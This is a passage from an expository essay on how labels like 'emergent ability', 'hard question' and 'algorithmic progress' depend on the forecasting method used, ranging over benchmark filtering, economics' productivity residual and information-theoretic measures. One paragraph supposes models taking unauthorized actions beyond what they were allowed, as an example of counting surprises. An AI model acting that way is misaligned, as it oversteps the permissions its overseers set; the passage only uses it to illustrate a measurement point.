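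These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and stores its notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the increase to letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. With an adapter for the provider's own system, it scored 99.9%, EconoTimes reported in October 2026. Astra's weights were the same in both cases, so how hard the games were for it depended on the harness.

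### What filtering does to rankings

Critics often argue that filtering puts the reference model at a disadvantage. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models. They used AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) had introduced as a form of filtering that needs less compute. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions and drops the questions that most of the classifiers get right.

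Stronger reference models generally produced tests that were harder for all models. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest reference, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about a third. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of reference. When the reference and the tested model shared a base, the tested model almost always fell several places and never rose. The filter also disproportionately kept questions whose labels human annotators had disagreed on. Phang and colleagues expect some reshuffling when all scores are close to chance, since a few questions can then change a model's rank.

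Using several reference models reduces the penalty for each but doesn't remove it. Suppose builders keep a question if fewer than half of four models answer it correctly. Model A's answer then affects whether a question is kept only when exactly one of the other three models gets it right. If there are 100 such questions and A gets 60 of them right, the builders discard those 60 and keep the 40 that A missed. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model can't gain from the effect of its own answers on which questions are kept, provided that the builders score the same answers they used for filtering.

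If the penalty came only from bad luck, collecting new answers would remove it. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Li found that it persisted when the models answered in a different prompt format, so some of the errors were stable. When one line of models supplied half of the reference panel, its other members were also at a modest disadvantage. Li also examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its builders had filtered it with a panel in which half the models were Llama 2 models or their descendants. The unusual changes in ranking were mostly among models scoring near chance and among Llama 2 descendants.

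A more basic criticism is that difficulty defined this way has no fixed content. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice questions that nobody was supposed to be able to answer from the options alone. The questions were filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5, with the question hidden, scored only 20.4%. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items. The options still contained clues, and the filter had removed only those that Haiku could use.

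### The case for filtering

Unless its questions are selected partly by difficulty, a test soon stops distinguishing the best models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a model can improve substantially while its score barely changes if the test has few questions at the difficulty level where the model improved. The paper examines 25 popular benchmarks and finds that this problem is common.

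Suppose two models answer 970 and 985 of 1,000 questions correctly, including the same 950. Without those 950, their scores are 40% and 70%. The gap grows from 1.5 to 30 points, but it is no more certain, because it still rests on a net difference of 15 questions. Li cites an analysis of this kind for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Rescoring the leading systems on only the problems that some but not all of the top twenty had solved spread out their scores, but no two neighbours in the ranking became statistically distinguishable. Precision improves when new questions, about as hard as the remaining 50, replace the ones removed. With 1,000 questions of that difficulty, each model's standard error would be about 1.5 points, so a 30-point gap would be far larger than sampling error could explain.

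The disadvantage to reference models also matters less if builders score only models that took no part in the filtering. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, checks whether such scores are fair. It filtered the questions with six models, scored a seventh, and repeated this until each of the seven had been left out once. In every case, the left-out model kept its rank from the unfiltered test. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, scored 73.9% on the full set, close to the pool's average of 73.2%. On questions filtered by the other six, it scored 61.3%, while those six averaged 56.2%. Much of this 5-point lead probably comes from the filtering, which lowers the scores of the models used for it.

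## What happens to these constructs as predictors improve

Just as a question stops being hard for AI when a new model answers it, emergent abilities, capability jumps and unexpected behaviour can disappear when someone finds a better forecasting method. Suppose an old predictor gave f_old for a result y, and a new one gives f_new. Then

y − f_old = (f_new − f_old) + (y − f_new)

The left side is the old residual. On the right, f_new − f_old is the part that the new predictor accounts for, and y − f_new is what remains. In the opening example, the forecaster expected 10% and the model scored 40%, so the old residual is 30 points. If the forecaster switches to the odds rule, which predicts 38%, the rule accounts for 28 of those points and 2 remain.

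The identity holds for any three numbers, so it isn't evidence that the new predictor is good. A forecaster who sets f_new to 40% after seeing the result leaves no residual but hasn't explained it.

### Four outcomes

The old residual may vanish, leaving only noise, like the 2 points in this example. It may also shrink without disappearing. Hints reduced the 13-point miss on the largest Delphi model to at most 3 points, and a second in-distribution test cut OpenCLIP's average effective robustness from 22.6 points to 1.3. Sometimes the residual turns out to have several causes that had been grouped under one name. Sometimes a residual of about the same size remains no matter which predictor anyone tries.

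A smaller residual is good evidence of an explanation only if the new predictor also does well on results that weren't used to build it. To find out whether a residual is noise, researchers can repeat the measurement. Noise will give a different residual each time, often with the opposite sign, while a systematic error will give one of about the same size. To show that a residual has several causes, researchers have to remove the proposed causes separately and together, and check that the residual changes by the expected amounts.

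Astronomy has a case of a stable remainder. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning faster than Newton's theory allowed. The excess, by later measurements, was 43 arcseconds a century, or about a hundredth of a degree. After his success with Neptune, he suggested that unseen bodies near the Sun were responsible. Astronomers could easily fit the anomaly by choosing the bodies' masses and orbits, but nobody found them. Einstein's general relativity, completed in 1915, also came after the anomaly was known. But it gave the 43 arcseconds without any constant that he could adjust to get the right answer, so unlike Le Verrier's explanation, it could have failed to fit.

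### Algorithmic progress

AI research has a residual of its own in "algorithmic progress", the improvement in AI systems that growth in training compute doesn't explain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made an influential estimate of it. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law that also depends on the publication year Y. In simplified form it is

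loss = A / (N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D·e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Y₀ is a reference year. A model published one year later performs as if it had e^a times as many parameters and e^b times as many training tokens. The formula has no term for algorithms. The constants a and b include any improvement over time that N and D don't account for.

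By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a saving of about 22,000-fold, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, and they observed no saving as large as 10,000-fold in their data. So the y in the identity, which later researchers have tried to explain, comes from a fitted model.

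The historical data also didn't show which kind of progress had occurred. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula. Versions in which the scaling exponents could differ or change over time predicted held-out models almost as well as the preferred version, in which progress multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale, so choosing between them required experiments.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced modern components of small models with older ones and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The switch to transformers from LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling until about 2017, made a much larger difference. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the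 transformer at one loss threshold and 29 times as much at a stricter one.

A saving grows like this when the two architectures have different scaling exponents. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−p) for the LSTM and as C^(−q) for the transformer, with q larger than p, then the transformer's saving at compute C is

saving(C) = k·C^(1 − p/q)

where k is a constant. The saving rises whenever developers spend more compute, even if nobody has invented anything since the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that all use one modern design and differ only in compute, which grows at the historical rate of 4.1-fold a year. Measured against an LSTM, algorithmic efficiency in this series improves by 63% a year. This is what one would get if the saving grew about 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Measured against an ordinary transformer,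 the design saves a constant factor of 2, and the rate of progress is zero.

They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for notable models in 2023, and compared the total with the earlier estimate. The shares in the table are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the 22,000-fold total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 59% |
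| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 | 13% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 10% |
| Unexplained | 6.5 | 19% |

In the identity, the old predictor's compute saving is a factor of 1, because under that predictor a given amount of compute always reaches the same loss. The new predictor's saving is a factor of 3,360, which accounts for 3.5 of the 4.3 orders of magnitude in the old residual and leaves 0.8.

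The explained part is quite uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The explained total has also changed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 6,930 instead of 3,360, apparently from an earlier version of the same analysis, which would leave only a factor of 3.2 unexplained. The comparison also seems to mix two periods. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold saving is measured from 2014, while Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012. At the 2.83-fold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the earlier study, eleven years would give a saving of about 93,000-fold and leave a factor of about 28 unexplained.

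*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports two other architectural changes whose savings increase with compute, so scale-dependent savings are not unique to the comparison with LSTMs.

### Better data under the same name

Training text is another candidate. Ho and colleagues had warned that their method couldn't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the improvement came from data, and considers "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for "the remainder after compute".

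Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

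If these savings were independent, they would multiply to about 44. But Patel and Han found that the two changes together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Crediting the data first gives a factor of 12 for data and about 1.25 for recipes, while crediting the recipes first gives 3.7 for recipes and about 4 for data. The components that Gundlach and colleagues tested also overlapped, saving 7.9-fold together although their separate savings multiplied to 21.7. When a residual has overlapping causes, its size doesn't determine how much to attribute to each. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values for a similar problem, averaging each factor's contribution over the possible orders of crediting. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to greater scale and 5–40% to algorithms.

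Patel and Han's models were tiny by current standards. They suspect that careful filtering of text matters less for large models, which have spare capacity, and that many recipe changes help only at scales they could not afford. The split between data and recipes could therefore be quite different at the frontier.

A further objection concerns y, because Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. According to an Epoch AI piece by Ho, Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks progress is fast. His best guess is about tenfold a year, including training after the main run, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Agreement between published rates offers little reassurance either. *The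 nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months and argues that they describe different things, one of them the cost of running models instead of training them.

Algorithmic progress has split into several causes and a remainder whose size is poorly known. Ho now thinks the name is probably a misnomer, but it remains in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for algorithmic efficiency gains of roughly two- to sixfold a year, which a reader could easily take as the rate at which researchers invent better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the gain comes from running a few older inventions with more compute. If so, efficiency gains would slow when compute stopped growing.

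### The productivity residual in economics

Economists had this argument sixty years earlier. They define the growth of total factor productivity as

productivity growth = output growth − Σ vⱼ·(growth of input j)

where vⱼ is the share of input j, such as labour or machinery, in total costs. In 1957 Robert Solow attributed seven-eighths of the growth in US output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949 to this residual, which he called technical change. Moses Abramovitz had described a similar result the year before as a measure of ignorance.

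Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) proposed in *The Explanation of Productivity Change* that almost no residual would remain if economists measured inputs and outputs accurately. They started from conventional figures for the US private economy from 1945 to 1965 and made five cumulative corrections.

| Correction | Output growth per year | Residual per year | Share of growth explained by inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
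| None | 3.49% | 1.60% | 52.4% |
| Better averaging across goods and inputs | 3.39% | 1.49% | 54.3% |
| Better price indexes for investment goods | 3.59% | 1.41% | 61.0% |
| How intensively firms used machines and workers | 3.59% | 0.96% | 71.6% |
| Capital weighted by rental value | 3.59% | 0.58% | 82.7% |
| Labour weighted by schooling | 3.59% | 0.10% | 96.7% |

The corrections changed the observed output as well as the prediction, so the simple identity doesn't quite apply. Most of the fall came from measured input growth, which rose from 1.83% to 3.47% a year.

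Jorgenson and Griliches still thought knowledge mattered, but they thought it belonged among the inputs because people acquire it at a cost, as they acquire machines. They also distinguished their claim from an empty one. If economists counted every rise in the price of an input's services as a rise in its quantity, the residual would be zero by definition, whatever happened in the economy. A predictor like that can't fail, just as astronomers could always fit Mercury's orbit by positing unseen bodies.

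Their result depended considerably on the starting year. They calculated that, with a 1953 start, all the corrections together reduce the residual from 2.12% to 0.72%. In *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969), Edward Denison added that their corrected series gives 0.74% from 1948. He considered 1945 an unsuitable starting year because the end of price controls had distorted the output figures. His own estimate for 1950 to 1962 was 1.37 points a year, while their method gave 0.30.

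The largest source of disagreement was the correction for how intensively firms used their capital. Jorgenson and Griliches had inferred it from the use of electric motors in manufacturing and assumed that the same trend held for all capital goods. By 1972, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity* (2021), they had revised their study and attributed much more of growth to productivity. In *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity* (1988), Griliches reviewed the criticism and still sympathized with the main argument of the 1967 paper. The residual had shrunk for good reasons, but the claim that it had almost vanished relied on a favourable starting year and an adjustment that didn't hold up well.

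### Underachievement as an error of prediction

Schools call a pupil an underachiever when their results fall well below what an aptitude test predicts. In *The Concepts of Over- and Underachievement* (1963), the psychologist Robert L. Thorndike argued that these residuals are largely errors of prediction, because the tests are imprecise, the same grade means different things in different classes, and aptitude is only one of the things that affect results. A passage from Milton Kornrich's 1965 collection *Underachievement*, quoted by the blogger philobiblius, similarly describes over- and underachievement as demonstrating "the inability to predict performance accurately".

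A simple calculation shows how much depends on the predictor. Put aptitude and achievement on the same scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and let r be the correlation between them. The best straight-line prediction for a pupil with aptitude x is

100 + r(x − 100)

With r at 0.6, a pupil with an aptitude of 130 should score 118. A teacher who expects 130 will think this pupil is underachieving by 12 points, and will think most other bright pupils are underachieving too.

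Even with the right line, the number of underachievers depends on r, because the residuals have a standard deviation of 15√(1 − r²). If they follow a bell curve and the tolerance is 15 points, the counts are as follows.

| Correlation between prediction and result | Standard deviation of residuals | Pupils who count as underachievers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.0 points | 12% |
| 0.7 | 10.7 points | 8% |
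| 0.8 | 9.0 points | 5% |
| 0.9 | 6.5 points | 1% |

If a school replaced a poor aptitude test with an excellent one, most of its underachievers would no longer be classified as such, even though no pupil had learned more. The last 1% might be impossible to remove because of measurement error. If the aptitude and achievement tests each correlate only 0.9 with a repeat of themselves, they can't correlate more than 0.9 with each other, even when the underlying abilities match perfectly. And if the school defined underachievers as the tenth of pupils whose achievement scores fell furthest below prediction, a better aptitude test wouldn't change their number.

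Some of the gaps have causes worth finding. A pupil may do worse than predicted because of poor eyesight that nobody has noticed. Once the school includes eyesight in its prediction, the pupil no longer counts as an underachiever, even though their eyesight hasn't improved.

### Counting surprises in different years

Counts of emergent abilities, like counts of underachievers, depend on how accurate the predictor is. Across the benchmarks that van Adrichem and colleagues studied, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. Suppose a result counts as surprising when it differs from the forecast by more than 10 points. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 75% of the results would be surprising without hints and 12% with them, even though the models and scores were the same. Comparing a list of emergent abilities from 2022 with one from 2026 therefore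 can't show whether abilities now appear more smoothly, unless the people who compiled the lists used the same forecasting method.

The published counts can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose researchers apply two forecasting methods to 100 tasks for each year's models.

| Models | Surprises under the 2022 method | Surprises under the 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| From 2022 | 40 | 15 |
| From 2026 | 50 | 20 |

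Each year's researchers would normally publish only the count from their own method, so the record would show a fall from 40 to 20. But the newer models produced more surprises than the older ones under either method. The count fell because better forecasting more than offset that increase.

Such a table is hard to fill in accurately. The new method may need information that nobody collected for the old models, such as their scores with hints. Its designers have also seen the 2022 results and may have chosen a method that happens to fit them. In that case, 15 is too low and the rise to 20 is overstated.

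A count of unexpected misbehaviour can fall while total misbehaviour rises. Suppose a developer's models take 40 unauthorized actions in one year, of which the safety team had predicted 10, and 60 the next year, of which it had predicted 50. Unexpected actions fall from 30 to 10 while unauthorized actions rise by half. The count of unexpected actions falls because the team understands its models better, not because the models behave better.

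Residuals can also grow because forecasters know less. If more developers kept their compute figures private, as Anthropic has for Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders would probably report more jumps even if progress were steady.

### Why a team should still track its own surprises

A measure of how far a result departs from a forecast can be useful even though it depends on whose forecast is used. Suppose a safety team expects a new model to score 20% on a test of dangerous abilities and has prepared safeguards that are adequate up to 30%. If the model scores 45%, the team is unprepared, even if a forecaster elsewhere expected 44%. The gap between the result and the team's own forecast matters to the team because it based its preparations on that forecast.

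The statement "this model made a jump" may become misleading when a better predictor arrives, but "this model scored 25 points above our March forecast, which extended a straight line through our last four models" will still be true. Another team can also use the second statement to work out whether the score would have surprised them too.

A team can also use past residuals to decide how much margin to leave. Suppose the result exceeded the forecast by more than 12 points in one of a team's last 20 forecasts, and its safeguards must be ready before a model passes 50%. For roughly a 95% chance of being ready in time, the team should start preparing for any model with a forecast of 38% or more. If a better method reduces that 1-in-20 miss to 5 points, the team can wait until the forecast reaches 45%. Twenty forecasts are a small sample, though, and the margin is reliable only if the next model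 resembles the earlier ones. A new training method could produce a much larger miss.

A team judged by whether models exceed its forecasts could avoid surprises by always forecasting a score of 100%. No model could exceed that forecast, but it would be useless for deciding when to prepare. The record therefore has to include results below the forecast as well as those above it.

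## Definitions that state or fix the predictor

A team's record of its surprises is useful to others only if each entry shows how the team made its forecast. The simplest remedy for a residually defined construct is therefore to keep it and state what its name leaves out.

### A reporting form

The form below has entries for all four parts of the definition and for the uncertainty of the result. The example is invented.

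| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | 61% |
| Metric | Share of 400 chemistry questions with exactly the right final answer, one attempt each, no tools |
| Predictor | Straight line through the log-odds of earlier scores, by release date |
| Information set | Scores of nine models released by 31 March 2026 |
| Forecast | 47%, published on 2 April 2026 |
| Residual | 14 points |
| Tolerance | 10 points, published with the forecast |
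| Uncertainty | Standard error of 2.4 points for the score and 5 for the forecast, so a 95% interval of 3 to 25 points for the residual |
| Label | Jump |

A reader who prefers a tolerance of 15 points can see that the result would not count as a jump. The interval also extends below the team's own tolerance of 10 points, so the model very probably beat the forecast but may not have beaten it by that much.

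A reader needs the nine earlier scores to try another predictor and the model's raw answers to try another metric. The words "no tools" belong in the form because the set-up can change a score greatly, as the harness did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

The definition also needs to specify whether its tolerance is absolute or relative. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which different models learn a set of tasks during training. When a task counted as learned at a score of 80%, the order was similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.88 between Amber and the OLMo-2 models. The correlations dropped substantially when the threshold was relative to each model's own best performance. If that threshold were 80% of the best score, a model that peaked at 20% would count as having learned the task at 16%, while a model that peaked at 95% would need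 76%.

### Baselines that stay fixed

If the team keeps using its April line for all later releases, the line becomes a frozen baseline. Two models released a year apart are then compared with the same predictor, so a difference between their residuals can't come from a revised fit.

A frozen baseline goes out of date. Suppose the best models improve by 5 points a year more than the line predicts. After four years, an ordinary release is 20 points above the line, so at a tolerance of 10 points even a fairly disappointing one counts as a jump. The residuals still rank models released on the same day, but the raw scores give the same ranking. The team can replace the line on a date it announces in advance and report residuals from both lines for a while so that readers can convert between them.

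Freezing a predictor also lets researchers test it. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) forecasts the point in training when a language model acquires induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The researchers fitted a constant to five models from Pythia, an open model family, and froze it before measuring six others. All six forecasts fell within the 25% margin they had registered, with a median error of 5%. But five of the six were Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the data, so most of the test used models closely related to those in the fit.

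*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) fixed two thresholds, one for an early sign of induction and one for the ability itself, before applying them to two generations of OLMo models, whose architectures and training data differ from Pythia's. It forecast that the early sign would appear before the ability, and the reverse order in any family would have refuted the forecast. In one generation, the sign was present after 8 billion training tokens and the ability after 12 billion. In the other, the sign was present after 1 billion and the ability after 21 billion. The forecast was right both times, but it concerned only the order of the two events and gave little information about when the ability would appear.

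### Forecasts registered in advance

Outsiders also need a way to check that nobody changed the predictor after seeing the result. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, used a method that takes little effort. Before collecting the data, the researchers wrote their main predictions and decision rules to files and recorded each file's timestamp and SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. One prediction was that a quantity called α* would be 0.435, with a margin of 0.03.

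The study acknowledges that these records are kept locally, not in a third-party registry. Someone who holds the only copy could replace both the file and the hash, or write ten predictions and publish only the one that came true. A third-party registry prevents the replacement, and a complete public list would reveal the other nine predictions.

Researchers can register a test of models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) concerns p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. On 25 March 2026, the researchers committed to the datasets, 11 configurations, the rules for reading and excluding answers, and the thresholds. They had developed this protocol on 14 older models and then ran it on six models released after that date, so they could not have adjusted it to the new models' answers.

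Registration also has drawbacks. The forecaster must choose the metric before seeing any answers, and the new model may write them in a format the scoring program can't read. The forecast may also be poor. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had language models predict benchmark scores before any experiments. The models had difficulty with exact scores but gave useful signals about which benchmarks would be harder, so a team in this position might do better to register a ranking.

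Registration also doesn't stop a team from choosing a weak predictor. A team that always registers "the same score as the last model" as its prediction will truthfully report jumps for as long as progress is fast.

### Re-scoring old results

When a better predictor arrives, a team can apply it to old results. Suppose a new method, using only data from before 31 March, predicts 56% on the chemistry test. The residual is then 5 points, and the model no longer counts as a jump. The team should add this as a second entry and keep the first. The new method must use only the earlier data, a rule Anthropic followed when it refitted its capability index at each past release date.

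Re-scoring takes the most work of these practices. With five predictors and 200 results, a team has to maintain 1,000 forecasts. Some methods, such as hinted forecasts, also need new test runs on old models, which developers may have withdrawn. A small residual in the second entry is also weaker evidence than one from a registered forecast, because it is calculated with hindsight.

### From one predictor to a class of predictors

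A definition can also use a class of predictors instead of a single one, and measure how well the best member of the class could do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) developed such a measure in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They started from the fact that Shannon's information theory ignores limits on an observer's computing power. An encrypted message contains as much Shannon information about an enemy's plans as the plain text does, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but the message may be useless to any real observer.

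Let X be the input, Y the answer, and V the class of predictors that the observer can use. Each predictor f turns an input into probabilities for the possible answers. It can also receive an empty input, written ∅. Then

H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) that any f in V achieves

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The last quantity, the predictive V-information, is how much the input can improve this class's predictions, measured in bits. It is never negative, because the class must allow its members to ignore the input. If V contains every function, the V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. For one class of linear predictors, it is proportional to R², the measure of fit that researchers used for materials and for effective robustness.

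The same data can be useless to one class of predictors and sufficient for another. For example, suppose two switches are each up or down at random, and a lamp is lit when exactly one of them is up. Predictors in the weak class can use the position of only one switch, while those in the strong class can use both. Without the switch positions, neither class can do better than assigning each state of the lamp a probability of one half, which gives a log loss of 1 bit.

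Weak class: 1 − 1 = 0 bits

Strong class: 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Suppose someone adds a third column to the data that records whether the switches differ. A weak predictor can read this column alone, so the information it can use rises from 0 to 1 bit. In Shannon's theory the column adds no information, because the other two columns already determine it. Decrypting a message similarly makes its information usable to a reader.

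### Difficulty relative to a class

A test builder can use this measure to define difficulty without relying on which questions a particular model happened to miss. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, call a dataset difficult for a class of models if it contains little information that the class can use. To estimate this, they fine-tune one copy of a model on the inputs and answers and another on the answers with blank inputs. For a single question x with answer y, the pointwise V-information is

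PVI = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Here g′ is the copy that received the inputs and g is the copy that did not. Suppose there are three equally common answers, so that g gives each a probability of one third. If g′ gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the PVI is 1.4 bits. If g′ gives it only 0.05, the PVI is −2.7 bits, which is negative because g gave the right answer a higher probability without the question.

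Low values can reveal faults in a test, and several of the hardest sentences in CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, had wrong labels. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The second sentence alone gave BERT, a 2018 Google language model, about half as much usable information as the full pair, but it should give almost none if the task requires comparing the two.

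Difficulty depends on the model more in some datasets than in others. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the PVI of individual questions across models and found correlations above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA. Part of the disagreement on CoLA is noise, because the dataset contains less usable information than SNLI. The agreement on SNLI may also be slightly inflated, since the models were of similar size and design.

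The definition refers to the best predictor in the class, but researchers can measure only the predictors they train. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained their models for too long, the models became less certain of the right answers, so the estimated V-information fell sharply while accuracy hardly changed. A badly trained model can therefore make a dataset look harder for the model's class than it is. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error from limited data, and the bound is looser for more complex classes.

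### Structure that a limited observer can find

V-information restricts which predictors are allowed, but not how much computation it takes to find one. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that the best predictor in a class may take too much computation for anyone to train. They propose a single limit, T, which in their experiments covers the computation for both training and use. They also separate randomness from structure that the observer has to learn, two things that prediction error combines.

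Among all programs P that run within the limit, they pick the one that minimizes

length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the program, and the second is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. For the winning program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, S_T, and the second is their time-bounded entropy, H_T.

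Suppose three programs describe the same output of a simple rule that someone has applied many times.

| Program | Running time | Length | Bits left to specify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the output as random | Short | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Recognizes recurring patterns | Medium | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Replays the rule exactly | Long | 60 | 0 | 60 |

An observer that can't run the third program within its time limit will choose the second, so the epiplexity is 200 bits and the entropy 500. An observer with more compute will choose the third, and the epiplexity falls to 60 bits. The observer with less compute has to learn more because the simpler program takes too long for it to run.

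Their definition of emergence builds on this difference. Let Φ be a rule that turns one state of a system into the next, and let T₁ be a budget that grows more slowly than T₂ as the system gets larger. The system is "epiplexity-emergent" if such budgets and some number of steps k exist for which

S_T₁(Φ(X) | X) − S_T₂(Φ(X) | X) stays bounded

S_T₁(Φᵏ(X) | X) − S_T₂(Φᵏ(X) | X) grows without limit

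The bar means that the observer knows the starting state. Over one step, both observers can apply the rule and need about the same amount of structure. Over many steps, the observer with more compute can still apply the rule repeatedly, while the one with less needs a growing list of regularities. In the Game of Life, these would be gliders, other moving and stationary shapes, and what happens when they collide.

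Unlike a definition based on prediction error, this definition does not count unpredictability alone as emergence. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under each of several simple rules. The models could not learn to predict the output of rule 30 at all, so its entropy was high and its epiplexity low. The output of rule 54 mixed randomness with learnable patterns, and its epiplexity was much higher. Under a definition based only on the size of the errors, rule 30 would be more emergent than rule 54.

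### What is proved about epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time. They also prove that data with unbounded epiplexity exist if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography assumes without proof that they exist. The second proof guarantees only that epiplexity grows logarithmically with the length of the data, and it doesn't identify an example.

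The epiplexity paper does not prove that any system meets its definition of emergence. According to the paper, a proof for the Game of Life would probably be difficult, because small changes to the rule can destroy the interesting patterns. The paper's evidence is an experiment with rule 54 over 64 steps. Some models predicted the final state directly, and others wrote out 16 states along the way. With little compute, the direct models gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as they learned more patterns. Beyond a certain compute budget, the step-by-step models suddenly gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped. This is the expected pattern, but the definition concerns what happens as a system grows without limit, which an experiment at one size can't establish.

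Measured epiplexity also depends on the estimation method. A quick estimate, the area under a model's training loss curve above its final loss, is typically several times larger than the more rigorous estimate, though the two usually rank datasets similarly. The measured value also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that the epiplexity of simulated price paths can fall sharply if the learner also receives the simulator's code.

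No one can yet use the definition to decide whether GPT-3's arithmetic was emergent, because the definition applies to a rule repeated on larger and larger systems, and a list of benchmark scores contains no such rule.

### Six robots in a circle

Some robotics researchers also define emergence relative to an observer. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) imagine an observer who sees six objects moving round a circle at constant speed. If the objects are parts of one rigid wheel, there is no emergence. If they are separate but follow fixed paths or outside forces, the emergence is "nominal". If each is a robot that turns one way when it sees another robot and the other way when it doesn't, and the circle results from these reactions, the emergence is "weak". The visible movements could be the same in all three cases.

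Vega and Nowzari generalise this. They claim that whenever a system produces a behaviour through one type of emergence, a different system could produce the same observable behaviour through the next type down. They support the claim with examples like the circle but give no formal proof. They conclude that the type depends entirely on the observer's perception and knowledge, and that people should define it relative to a stated knowledge base, much as Hempel and Oppenheim defined emergence relative to a stated theory.

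By definition, nominal and weak emergence differ in whether each robot's movement depends on the others, which is a fact about the robots. An observer who thinks the robots run on fixed paths when they are reacting to each other is mistaken. The example supports only the narrower conclusion that the movements alone don't reveal the type of emergence, so a report should say what else the observer knew. Opening up a robot could show which type it is.

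### Choosing the class

Naming a class or a baseline lets people compare claims that would otherwise seem to conflict. One researcher can say that the switches contain no usable information about the lamp and another that they contain 1 bit, and both are right for the class they named. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the common scale of bits as the main strength of V-information because it allows a wide range of comparisons.

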